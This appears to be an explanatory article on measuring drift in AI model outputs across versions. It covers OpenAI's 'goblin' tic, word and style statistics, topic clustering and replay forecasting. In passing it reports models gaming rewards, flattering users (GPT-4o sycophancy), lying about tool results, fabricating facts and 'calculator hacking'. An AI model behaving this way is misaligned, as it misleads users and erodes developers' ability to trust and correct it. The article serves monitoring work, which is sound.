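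An outside measurement is less encouraging, although it covers models from many companies. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to a range of models and used another model to count the considerations for and against the user's leaning in each reply. Every model gave more considerations for than against, and the average had shown no significant trend since 2024. If all available models share a bias, comparing each new one with its predecessor or its rivals won't reveal it. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, raises a related doubt in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* about what the tests would have shown even if the company had run them.

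The early warning about GPT‑4o came from people who talked to the model before release. OpenAI was not tracking sycophancy, although it had the users and answers needed for a useful count.

### Two words in November 2025

OpenAI first noticed the creature words after it launched GPT‑5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to add both words to the check. OpenAI reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

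The company did not find the rise especially alarming. It has published only the percentages, but if "goblin" had appeared in 1 of every 100,000 answers, a 175% rise would bring it to 2.75 per 100,000. At that rate, most users would never see the word, and it would not hurt anyone.

As evidence about training, the frequency's growth was more worrying than its level. A rise of 175% multiplies the frequency by 2.75, which is roughly the effect of a reward uplift of 0.1 when the penalty weight β is 0.1. If the reward stays in use, its effect can compound from one model to the next.

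The figure was a good reason to look at the breakdown by product condition, although it did not prove on its own that a reward was at fault. OpenAI does not report looking at that breakdown until the next wave of complaints.

### GPT‑5.4 and the Nerdy personality

That wave came with GPT‑5.4 in March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a post on the forum Hacker News, pants2 complained of finding "goblin" in almost every conversation and three times in one exchange of four messages. The model used the word as a metaphor in answers unrelated to folklore, as in "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". Other commenters guessed that such metaphors were an efficient way to describe messy systems, or that the word was a deliberate watermark.

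Android Authority's *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while* puts the increase between GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4 at nearly 40-fold. That figure probably covers only answers given in the Nerdy personality, not all of ChatGPT. Nerdy was one of several styles users could select, and its system prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor".

OpenAI now broke the count down by personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The remaining 97.5% of responses held the other 33.3%, so the ratio of mentions per response is

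$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI points out that an internet trend would have spread these mentions more evenly.

The ratio shows where to look but reveals little about the cause. The Nerdy prompt told the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness, which OpenAI accepts as part of the explanation. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI had to examine the reward scores before it could attribute the pattern to a reward.

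### What the scores showed

OpenAI used Codex to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it consistently favoured answers with these words, scoring them higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which answers with goblins scored higher, not how much higher they scored. In the other 23.8%, those answers scored the same or lower. OpenAI has not published the size of the increase, which one would need to predict how far the word should spread.

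OpenAI also hasn't published the number of datasets. The smallest number that can give 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive. If a reward had no real preference and each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more of 21 would come out positive about 1.3% of the time. That is decent evidence against a reward that was already suspected, but much weaker evidence if the audit checked dozens of rewards and picked the most extreme. Here, the breakdown by personality had already pointed to Nerdy, which makes a coincidence less likely.

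Comparing answers to the same task removes differences in topic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin" on the score. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. An auditor could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and scoring both versions.

### How the goblins left the Nerdy personality

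OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of goblin mentions appeared without it. The company therefore tracked mentions during training both with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though from a much lower starting rate without the prompt.

The amplification formula treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change where the reward doesn't apply. But the model behaved almost as if the reward applied everywhere. The same parameters produce the answers in every setting, so training that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

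When a word's use grows by the same proportion in every condition, the ratio between conditions doesn't change. A developer who monitored only the ratio between Nerdy and the other conditions could therefore have missed the growth. Monitoring only the total would not have shown which condition to investigate.

OpenAI also describes how the tic can spread through fine-tuning data. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the favoured answers contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often, and some of its answers are used as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforces the tic further.

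A simple model shows when such a loop gets out of hand. Let q₀ be a word's rate in fresh fine-tuning data, s the share of the data that comes from the previous model, and m the factor by which reinforcement learning multiplies the rate. If a model picks up whatever rate is in its data, its rate before reinforcement learning, a, changes from one version to the next as

$$a_{\text{next}} = (1-s)\,q_0 + s\,m\,a$$

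If s × m is below 1, the rate levels off. With m at 2.7 and a fifth of the data reused, it does so at about 1.7 times q₀. If s × m is above 1, which with the same m means reusing more than 37% of the data, the word becomes more common with each version until it is no longer rare. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much data it reuses.

In the same equation, removing the reward sets m to 1, but a fraction s of the excess still passes to the next model, so removing the reward is not enough. If half the data is reused, half of the excess remains.

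### GPT‑5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and the overall rate of creature words in GPT‑5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users then saw the word "goblin" as often as everyone else did, its overall rate would have fallen by about two-thirds without any change to the model.

The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT‑5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". A wider search identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Although GPT‑5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT‑5.4 had.

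OpenAI's employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT‑5.5 in Codex. This was before release but too late to change the training, so the company added an instruction instead. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which barred the model from mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Users found the instruction in late April, and OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

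In between, outsiders tried to check whether the habit was real. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, plotted creature words in its own traffic by model and confirmed the trend. The post also describes about an hour of direct questions to five GPT models, ten times each. Asked without a system prompt what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT‑5 and GPT‑5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the three newer models never did. The post presents the results as evidence against a training artefact, but OpenAI's account soon showed that the habit was one. A habit of using goblins as metaphors in unrelated answers need not appear when someone asks about fantasy, and ten answers are far too few to find a word that most answers lack. Arena's count covered ordinary use, where the habit did appear.

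The November count came after some users had already complained, but about four months before the much larger rise in GPT‑5.4 and even longer before GPT‑5.5. If OpenAI had split the count by personality and compared reward scores then, it might have removed the reward before either model was finished. It is not known whether the concentration in Nerdy was already visible in November.

### Superficial fix or wider problem?

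Some critics called the repair superficial. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay published the week after OpenAI's account, describes it as asking the model nicely not to do it. That is fair for GPT‑5.5 in Codex, where the instruction left the learned habit in place. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the creatures back. But the company also removed the reward and cleaned the data, so the criticism is less fair to the response as a whole. OpenAI's account gives no count from a model trained entirely after those changes, so it doesn't show how well they worked.

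The essay argues more broadly that the goblins exposed a general weakness in training, and that people noticed only because the flaw appeared as a single noun that a text search can find. Other rewards may leak into settings where they don't belong and change how often a model calls tools, how it formats answers or how confidently it states things. The author thinks such leaks are probably much more common than the ones people discover. That is plausible, since people can only write about defects they notice, but neither the essay nor OpenAI estimates how common the leaks are.

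*OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* describes GPT‑4o's sycophancy as part of a pattern of training for good surface behaviour without attention to what the model learns underneath. Its author has since told readers to discount much of the post. Commenters also disputed one of its three examples, the strange reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, but agreed that the sycophancy was serious.

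OpenAI partly concedes the charge of a wider problem. It says that behaviour learned through reinforcement learning in one condition can spread to unrelated situations. It also says the investigation produced new tools for auditing behaviour and fixing problems at their root. Those tools can trace a word once somebody has suggested it, but for GPT‑5.1 the suggestion came from a researcher who happened to have seen "goblin" a few times. People are much less likely to notice a shift in formatting or confidence.

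## Measuring words, style and topics across model versions

A developer must routinely measure many features of every release to find shifts before anyone happens to notice them. Words, style and topics each need their own methods, and a careless count of any of them can falsely indicate drift or miss real drift.

### Counting words

The basic measure is the number of times a word appears divided by all the words the model wrote, usually stated per million. A raw total would rise whenever the new version had more users, and a rate per answer would rise whenever answers got longer, as they did on health questions between GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4.

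The developer also has to decide what counts as the same word. Linguists often count lemmas, or dictionary forms, so that "delve", "delves" and "delved" make one entry. This combines counts that would otherwise be split across several forms. Counting phrases of two to five words catches habits such as "it's worth noting", in which each word is ordinary. But there are far more possible phrases than words, and most are rare, so their counts are noisier.

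Small technical choices in how words are counted can greatly change the results. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) compared essays by six models from a 2024 collection with essays that six newer models wrote from the same prompts. The models used eight different characters for the apostrophe in contractions such as "don't". A search for only the ordinary apostrophe would miss contractions written with the other characters, and if a new version switched to the curly one, the count would fall to zero even though the model still used contractions.

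With all eight characters included, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 30,612 contractions per million words on one topic, twelve times the older Haiku's rate of 2,550. GPT‑5.4 Mini used 1,236. Negative contractions were 32 times as common in the newer group of models as in the older one, but only about nine times as common with Haiku 4.5 left out. A single product condition can distort a company-wide average in the same way.

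A list of words to watch also goes out of date. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found that the characteristic style words of five models depended more on a model's release year than on its developer. EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model from December 2024, shared many of these words with OpenAI's 2024 model, while Claude Sonnet 5, from 2026, mostly used newer ones. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, but a list from 2024 would have undercounted AI style in 2026. Developers can update their lists with searches that don't require a starting list.

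### Ranking the changes

Thousands of words will change slightly in frequency between any two model versions, and the obvious ways of ranking those changes work badly. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed this in *Fightin’ Words*, using US Senate speeches about abortion. Subtracting one party's word rates from the other's put "to" and "the" near the top, because the rates of common words vary most in absolute terms. Ranking by ratios put rare words near the top instead. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants.

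Their solution is to take the logarithm of the odds ratio and divide it by its standard error, the typical size of its random variation. Call the old version A and the new one B. Let y be the number of times a version used the word and n the number of words it wrote in total. Then

$$\delta = \ln\frac{y_B+\alpha}{n_B+\alpha_0-y_B-\alpha} - \ln\frac{y_A+\alpha}{n_A+\alpha_0-y_A-\alpha}$$

$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_B+\alpha}+\dfrac{1}{y_A+\alpha}}}$$

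Here α is the number of imaginary uses of the word that the analyst adds to its count in each version, and α₀ is the sum of these additions over the whole vocabulary. Statisticians call this a Dirichlet prior.

Suppose a developer has a million words of output from each version, and a word rises from 40 uses to 110, the same 175% increase that OpenAI found for "goblin". With a negligible α, the log ratio is ln(110/40), or 1.01. The standard error is the square root of 1/40 + 1/110, or 0.18, so the z-score is about 5.5. A score that high would almost never occur by chance if the uses were independent. With a tenth as much text, the counts would be 4 and 11, and the z-score would drop to 1.7.

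The prior changes the scores of rare words most. Monroe and colleagues recommend making α proportional to the word's frequency in a larger collection, which here could be the answers of many earlier versions. If the prior is worth 500,000 words, a word that normally occurs once per million gets half an imaginary use in each version. If that word occurs three times in the new sample and never in the old, its raw ratio is infinite, but its z-score is only 1.3, so it falls far down the list. If the word in the main example normally occurs 60 times per million, it gets 30 imaginary uses in each version and still scores 4.7. In the Senate speeches, a prior of this kind replaced words like "the" and "of" in the Republican top 20 with words like "infant" and "brutal".

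A high z-score is strong evidence that a word's frequency changed, but the change may be small. If "the" went from 50,000 to 52,000 per million, it would score above 6, ahead of the word that nearly tripled. A developer therefore needs to see the ratio beside the score. Monroe and colleagues acknowledge that the score also provides no cutoff for deciding which words are worth investigating.

### When a few conversations supply most of the uses

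The standard error of 0.18 is right only if each use of the word is independent of the others. In practice the uses cluster, because a single story about a goblin can contain the word thirty times.

If xᵢ is the number of uses in conversation i, and conversations are many and similar in length, each version contributes roughly

$$\frac{\sum x_i^2}{\left(\sum x_i\right)^2}$$

to the squared standard error of the log ratio. With 110 single uses this is 110/110², or 1/110, as before. The table keeps the old version's 40 uses in 40 separate conversations and changes only how the new version's 110 uses are spread.

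| Where the 110 uses occur | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| One each in 110 conversations | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| 22 each in 5 conversations | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 80 in one conversation, one each in 30 others | 0.75 | 1.4 |

In the last row, leaving out a single conversation would turn the rise into a fall, from 40 uses to 30.

In *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016) compared how often male and female authors used the name "Matilda" in 409 works of British fiction. Men used it 56.7 times per million words and women 20.2 times. A standard chi-square test, which treats every word as independent, gave a probability below 0.0001 of a gap this large arising by chance. But all 408 of the men's uses came from one book. Tests that treated each book as one observation gave a probability of 0.44 or 0.78, depending on the method.

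They also split the books into two groups at random, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. Tests that assume words occur independently still found too many significant differences. The size of the error varied with how unevenly each word was spread, so a stricter cutoff for all words would not have fixed it.

The conversation is the natural unit for a chat assistant, so the developer calculates the word's rate in each conversation and compares the rates between the two model versions. One way to do this is with a bootstrap, in which a program draws conversations at random from each version's set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the difference varies. If some people have many conversations, it is safer to draw users instead of conversations.

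A simpler option is to measure the share of conversations that contain the word. In the table's second row, the number of such conversations falls from 40 to 5, even though total uses nearly triple. This measure ignores repetition within a conversation, which can be what users complain about, so both numbers are worth recording.

Neither count shows whether a use was appropriate, so someone has to read a sample to find out. In OpenAI's data, most uses of "frog" were appropriate.

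### Counting features of style

Length is the easiest feature of style to measure, but a limit on answer length can distort the measurement. In Rudnicka and Juzek's study, GPT‑5.4 Mini hit the limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 16% of its answers on health misinformation. Including those answers at their cut-off length understates how long the model's answers would have been, and so does leaving them out, because they are the longest. A developer can report the median length, which a modest number of cut-off answers barely affects, and the share of answers that hit the limit.

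Formatting is easy to count because models mark lists, headings and bold type with fixed symbols, and emoji have their own character codes. These counts depend heavily on how the product is set up. *The Last Fingerprint* had twelve models write essays on ten topics, with and without an instruction to use plain prose. The instruction removed all lists, headings and bold type in eleven models and nearly all in the twelfth, but GPT‑4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, down from 10.6. In an app whose system prompt asks for plain prose, a reward that favours lists might therefore have no visible effect on the list count.

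The same paper found between 0.33 and 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words in eight published essays by people. That range is too wide to give a useful human norm, so a model's own earlier versions make a better baseline. The rate for each model is also rough, because it comes from only ten essays per setting.

Reward defects often affect how answers begin and end. A program can record the first three words and the last sentence of every answer, then report how often the most common ones appear. In Rudnicka and Juzek's collection, 46% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers opened with a safety disclaimer, compared with 0.2% of GPT‑5.4 Mini's. The share had risen across Claude versions and dropped sharply across GPT versions, so an average across companies would have hidden both changes.

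Hedges such as "perhaps" and "I'm not sure" are worth counting because Fein and colleagues found that reward models can give lower scores to correct answers that express doubt. A falling count could be an early sign of this defect. It could also mean that the new model is more accurate and has less reason to hedge, so the count is most informative alongside a measure of accuracy.

### Lexical diversity

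A model that exploits its reward sometimes becomes repetitive. The traditional measure of variety is the type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. But this ratio falls as a text gets longer, because writers keep reusing words like "the". In Rudnicka and Juzek's comparison, GPT‑3.5 had the highest ratios, around 0.5 to 0.6, largely because its answers were short. Its vocabulary was among the smallest for the same reason, since vocabulary grows with length.

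The moving-average type–token ratio (MATTR) avoids this by calculating the ratio in a window of fixed size, sliding the window along one word at a time, and averaging:

$$\text{MATTR} = \frac{1}{N-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-w+1}\frac{V_i}{w}$$

Here N is the length of the text, w the size of the window and Vᵢ the number of different words in the i-th window. *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* (2025) notes that several recent studies recommend MATTR as the only index that text length doesn't affect, though researchers proposed another in the 1960s.

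An alternative, MTLD, measures how many words a text runs on average before its type–token ratio drops to 0.72. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of models that play patients with depression, calculates MTLD forwards and backwards and averages the two scores. It scores only conversations with at least 100 tokens from the patient, because scores for shorter texts are unstable.

MATTR misses any repetition that doesn't fit inside the window. If a model writes the same 100-word paragraph twice, the ordinary type–token ratio halves, but MATTR with a 20-word window barely changes. It also misses repetition across answers, so a model could begin every answer with the same sentence and still have a normal MATTR.

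### Style checks as alarms during training

Some researchers already use these measures to catch reward hacking. *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write more grammatical Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. Human preference data are scarce in these languages, so the reward came from parsers, which are programs that analyze a sentence's grammatical structure. A model can get a high reward from a parser by writing simple, repetitive sentences, so the reward also included MATTR.

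Before evaluating a model, they ran it on 200 prompts it had not seen in training and flagged it if any of three things happened:

- MATTR, with a 20-token window, fell by more than 0.10 from the starting model.
- More than 15% of the four-word sequences in an answer were repeats.
- The share of sentences that the reward's parser accepted exceeded the quality score from a second, independent parser by more than 0.20.

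The diversity alarm alone would have missed one of the clearest failures. Training a Danish model on the parser reward without MATTR lowered its MATTR from 0.903 to 0.831, too small a drop to trigger the alarm. The gap between the two parsers exposed the problem. In a cruder Danish run with a pass-or-fail reward, MATTR fell to 0.66, which would easily have set off the alarm.

A model trained on the full reward is even less likely to trigger the MATTR alarm, because keeping MATTR high increases its reward. In Icelandic, MATTR rose from 0.840 to 0.912 during training. Including MATTR in the reward weakens it as an alarm, much as thumbs-up rates were a poor check on a model that OpenAI had trained with thumbs-up clicks. The second parser was more useful because it was not part of the reward.

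The thresholds didn't carry over between languages either. The second Icelandic parser was trained on historical texts and disagreed with the first so often that even the untrained model had a gap of 0.465. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues therefore flagged an Icelandic model if its success rate rose on the first parser, which the reward used, but fell below its starting level on the second. One rival training method failed this test because its success rate rose from 70.4% to 82.7% on the first parser and fell from 75.8% to 71.8% on the second.

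A model can also judge style. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested training models with help from a lie detector, which reads a model's internal activity and flags answers that may be deceptive. To check whether the trained models were exploiting the reward, the researchers had GPT‑4o score each batch of answers from 0 to 1, once for strange text, such as repeated tokens, and once for templated style, such as identical openings.

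Most Llama-based models had only mild habits, such as starting with "Certainly". But Qwen3‑0.6B, the smallest model in the study, began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", followed by a phrase like "I must inform you". Many of those answers were truthful, so Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a style that earned high rewards regardless of content. This repeated opening therefore pointed to a weakness in the reward, but it did not reliably identify which answers were deceptive.

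The judge found the "Unfortunately" habit without anyone listing the word beforehand. A table of first words would also have found it, with less computation and the same result on every run. A judge's scores may shift when its maker updates it, so developers should use the same version of the judge to score both model versions.

### Grouping conversations by topic

The best-documented system for measuring topics is Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating what task the user wanted done. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then groups the summaries. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups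 stop changing. Finally, a model names the groups and arranges them into broader categories.

Users share private matters with chatbots, so Clio shows analysts only groups of conversations. The summaries leave out personal details, Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model checks the group descriptions for private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size.

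The minimum topic size can create false drift. If the minimum is 50 conversations and a topic averages about 50 per sample, the topic will drop out of roughly half the samples. On a chart, it would seem to vanish and return even if people's interest in it hadn't changed.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Anthropic has used it to watch for unexpected problems after the October 2024 launch of a model that could operate a computer, and before that year's US elections. It also revealed a network of accounts that were generating keywords for search-engine spam, although none of the conversations broke the rules on its own. For such safety work, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and restricts access to the results to a few authorised staff.

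These uses mostly concern what people ask for, whereas a reward defect changes what appears in the model's replies. If a user asks about a contract and the model replies with a goblin metaphor, a summary of the task will mention only the contract. Clio's first step can extract other information, so a developer could use it to identify what the assistant introduced that the user hadn't. Clio can also show how often the model refused within each group, which helps developers distinguish a change in refusals from a change in what people ask about.

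According to the Clio paper, Clio is no use for rare behaviour and can't prove that a pattern is absent. It can also give several groups nearly the same description.

### How unstable groups look like drift

Suppose Clio puts 3% of January's conversations in one group, "job applications". In February it produces two groups instead, "CVs" with 1.6% and "cover letters" with 1.4%. A chart that matches groups by name or by closest meaning could show job applications falling by almost half, though their total share is still 3%. K-means can produce such a split just by starting from different centres, and so can a change in the number of groups, the embedding model or the summariser.

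A better classifier changes the results even when the categories stay fixed. Suppose a topic is one of 20 categories and makes up 1% of conversations. A classifier that mislabels 6% of conversations, spreading them evenly over the other categories, will report the topic at about 1.25%, because more conversations are wrongly added to a small category than wrongly left out of it. If an upgrade halves the error rate, the reported share falls to about 1.13%, a drop of a tenth, even though the topic is as common as before. Tamkin and colleagues plan to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models, which should improve its privacy protection but would make old and new figures harder to compare.

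The simplest safeguard is to pool the conversations from both versions, group them once, and compare each version's share of every group. For a long series, a developer can freeze the group centres and the summarising model, and assign each new conversation to the nearest old group. This forces new topics into old groups where they don't belong, so it helps to track how many conversations lie far from every centre. Running k-means several times on the same data shows how much the shares vary with the choice of starting centres alone.

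### What a usable dashboard holds

A useful dashboard breaks down every statistic by model version and product condition, and compares each figure with a baseline. The invented numbers below show one word's rate per million.

| Condition | Fixed older version | Previous version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Playful personality | 40 | 200 | 300 |
| Coding app | 5 | 5 | 5 |

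The default setting shows a rise of only 11% over the previous version, but it has doubled since the older version, and the playful personality has risen more than sevenfold. Each cell should also include the number of conversations behind it, so that readers don't mistake one long story about goblins for a trend.

The fixed baseline helps catch slow change that comparisons between consecutive versions can miss. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) compared 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. Writing style changed less from 2022 to 2023 than between any other two consecutive years, and nearly all the other recent yearly changes were small too. Yet the change from 2016 to 2026 was the largest over any ten years, at 1.365 on the paper's scale of stylistic distance, compared with 1.124 for the next largest. Many small changes in the same direction had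 added up. Similarly, a word whose frequency grows by 10% with every release will have doubled after eight releases, even if no change between consecutive releases looks alarming.

Comparing only the first and last versions can miss changes in between. Parikh scored how far each model's answers depart from the usual choices when someone asks it to name, say, a colour or a dance. DeepSeek's v3‑0324 scored 1.61, v3.2 scored 3.23, and two v4 models scored 1.89 and 1.81, so anyone who skipped v3.2 would have missed the doubling. Parikh also followed each company's models separately, since an average over all of them could change just because different companies released models that year.

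Stored answers from an old version make a risky baseline. Rudnicka and Juzek reran one of the 2024 models, Mistral‑7B, with the same prompts and the closest settings they could manage. Their two runs gave 3,631 and 3,688 contractions per million words, within 2% of each other but nearly a quarter higher than the 2,956 in the stored answers from 2024. Since the model was the same, most of that gap probably came from differences in software or settings. Rerunning the old version alongside the new one, with the same software and counting program, avoids the problem.

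A dashboard that tracks 30 statistics in ten conditions against two baselines makes 600 comparisons for each release, and some of them will look alarming by chance.

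## Telling a changed model from changed users and prompts

A word can become much more common in a product while the model stays exactly the same. Suppose it occurs in 1% of answers under a playful setting and in 0.01% of answers elsewhere. If the playful setting produces 2.5% of all answers, the overall rate is

$$0.025 \times 1\% + 0.975 \times 0.01\% \approx 0.035\%$$

or about 35 in 100,000. If the setting grows to 5% of traffic, the overall rate rises to about 60 in 100,000, an increase of 71%. The model behaves as before, and only the popularity of the setting has changed. This is a mix shift, a change in an overall rate that comes from different users, prompts or settings.

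A shift in the mix of traffic can also hide a real change in the model. Suppose a new version uses the word in 2% of playful answers, up from 1%, while the playful setting's share of traffic falls from 2.5% to 1%. The overall rate falls by 14%, even though the rate has doubled in the setting where the word was already most common.

The mix of users and prompts can change when students return in September, after a news event, or when an app brings in programmers. Changes after a model release are especially hard to attribute, because a launch often brings publicity, new users and new features along with the new model.

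### Comparing within conditions and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to compare the two versions within each product condition. In the first example, neither rate changes, so the false alarm disappears. In the second, the comparison clearly shows that the rate doubled under the playful setting.

But a condition can have its own mix of users and prompts. The playful setting might attract more people who play fantasy games. Splitting the data further by language and topic helps until the groups become too small. Ten conditions, five languages and twenty topics make 1,000 groups, so a million answers would leave an average of 1,000 in each. A word that appears in 0.01% of answers would turn up in about one group in ten.

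Reweighting combines the groups into one number again, using the same mix for both versions:

$$R = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Here rₖ is the word's rate in condition k for a given model version, and wₖ is a fixed share of traffic for that condition. Demographers call this direct standardisation and use it to compare death rates in populations with different age distributions. The table shows a case in which both the traffic mix and the model change.

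| Version | Playful share of traffic | Rate in playful answers | Rate elsewhere | Overall rate | Rate at the old mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.035% | 0.035% |
| New | 5% | 1.2% | 0.01% | 0.070% | 0.040% |

The overall rate doubles, but it rises by only 14% when the mix is held constant. Using the new mix for both versions would give 17%, because playful answers would then count for more. Either mix is reasonable as long as both versions use the same one.

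The groups used for reweighting should depend only on facts fixed before the model answered. If a new version prolongs conversations, for example, reweighting by conversation length would remove part of the model's own effect. Reweighting can't correct for a difference between users that nobody recorded, such as how many of them like fantasy.

### Randomising users between versions

An A/B test accounts for differences in users and prompts that the company hasn't recorded. If the company randomly assigns enough users to the old or new version, the two groups will have nearly the same mix of tastes, topics and habits. Both versions have to run at the same time, because last month's users may differ from this month's. Assigning each user to one version is safer than assigning each conversation separately, because someone who sees both versions may carry expectations from one to the other.

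The conversations in the two groups still diverge after the first answer. If one version jokes about goblins and users joke back, its later answers will mention goblins even more. The model does cause these extra mentions, and users see them, but they make the measured difference larger than the difference on any single prompt. Comparing only the first answer in each conversation removes this feedback.

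The drawback of using this test as an early warning is that real people receive the new model. A small test exposes fewer people to it but also produces few examples of a rare word.

### Replaying recorded conversations

Replay gives each version the same recorded openings and collects the answers without showing them to users. Because the prompts are identical, a mix shift cannot explain a difference between the versions. The most thorough published test is OpenAI's study of June 2026, in which Williams and colleagues call the method Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

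1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search those answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind on it, and use the share of answers that fail as a forecast of the rate after release.
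5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT‑5, GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4. They came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and OpenAI removed identifying information beforehand. The sample left out business accounts, Codex, developers' own apps and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat better than other uses.

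Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, extremism and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include inventing tool results, presenting made-up facts as true and claiming to work in the background. GPT‑5 Thinking graded the final answer in each conversation.

### What the forecasts got right

Replay did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult prompts from real use that had made earlier models misbehave. They tested both methods on nine kinds of forbidden content across three changes of model. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 comparisons. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

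Some of that gap comes from extremist content. Every model scored zero for it on the difficult prompts, so those scores could not predict the direction of change, which accounts for three of their six misses. Without this category, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Replay had no advantage in the other 14 comparisons, where the changes were small. It was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times.

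Replay was wrong about only one of the large changes. It predicted that the rate of disallowed sexual content would fall by a third between GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, but the actual rate rose by two-thirds.

Forecasts of the rates were rougher. According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 answers would be about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others, and a forecast that repeated the old rates would probably correlate strongly too.

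### No overall gain over assuming no change

Williams and colleagues tested that simpler forecast on GPT‑5.4, using GPT‑5.2's real rates as the prediction. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts. The table shows some of replay's successes and failures.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT‑5.2 in real use | Replay forecast for GPT‑5.4 | GPT‑5.4 in real use |
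|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall sharply, but that rate more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

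Replay beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split favors replay, because a no-change forecast has to be wrong where a large change occurred. A developer also doesn't know before release which categories those will be. Still, a no-change forecast can never give a warning, so equal average accuracy doesn't make the two methods equally useful.

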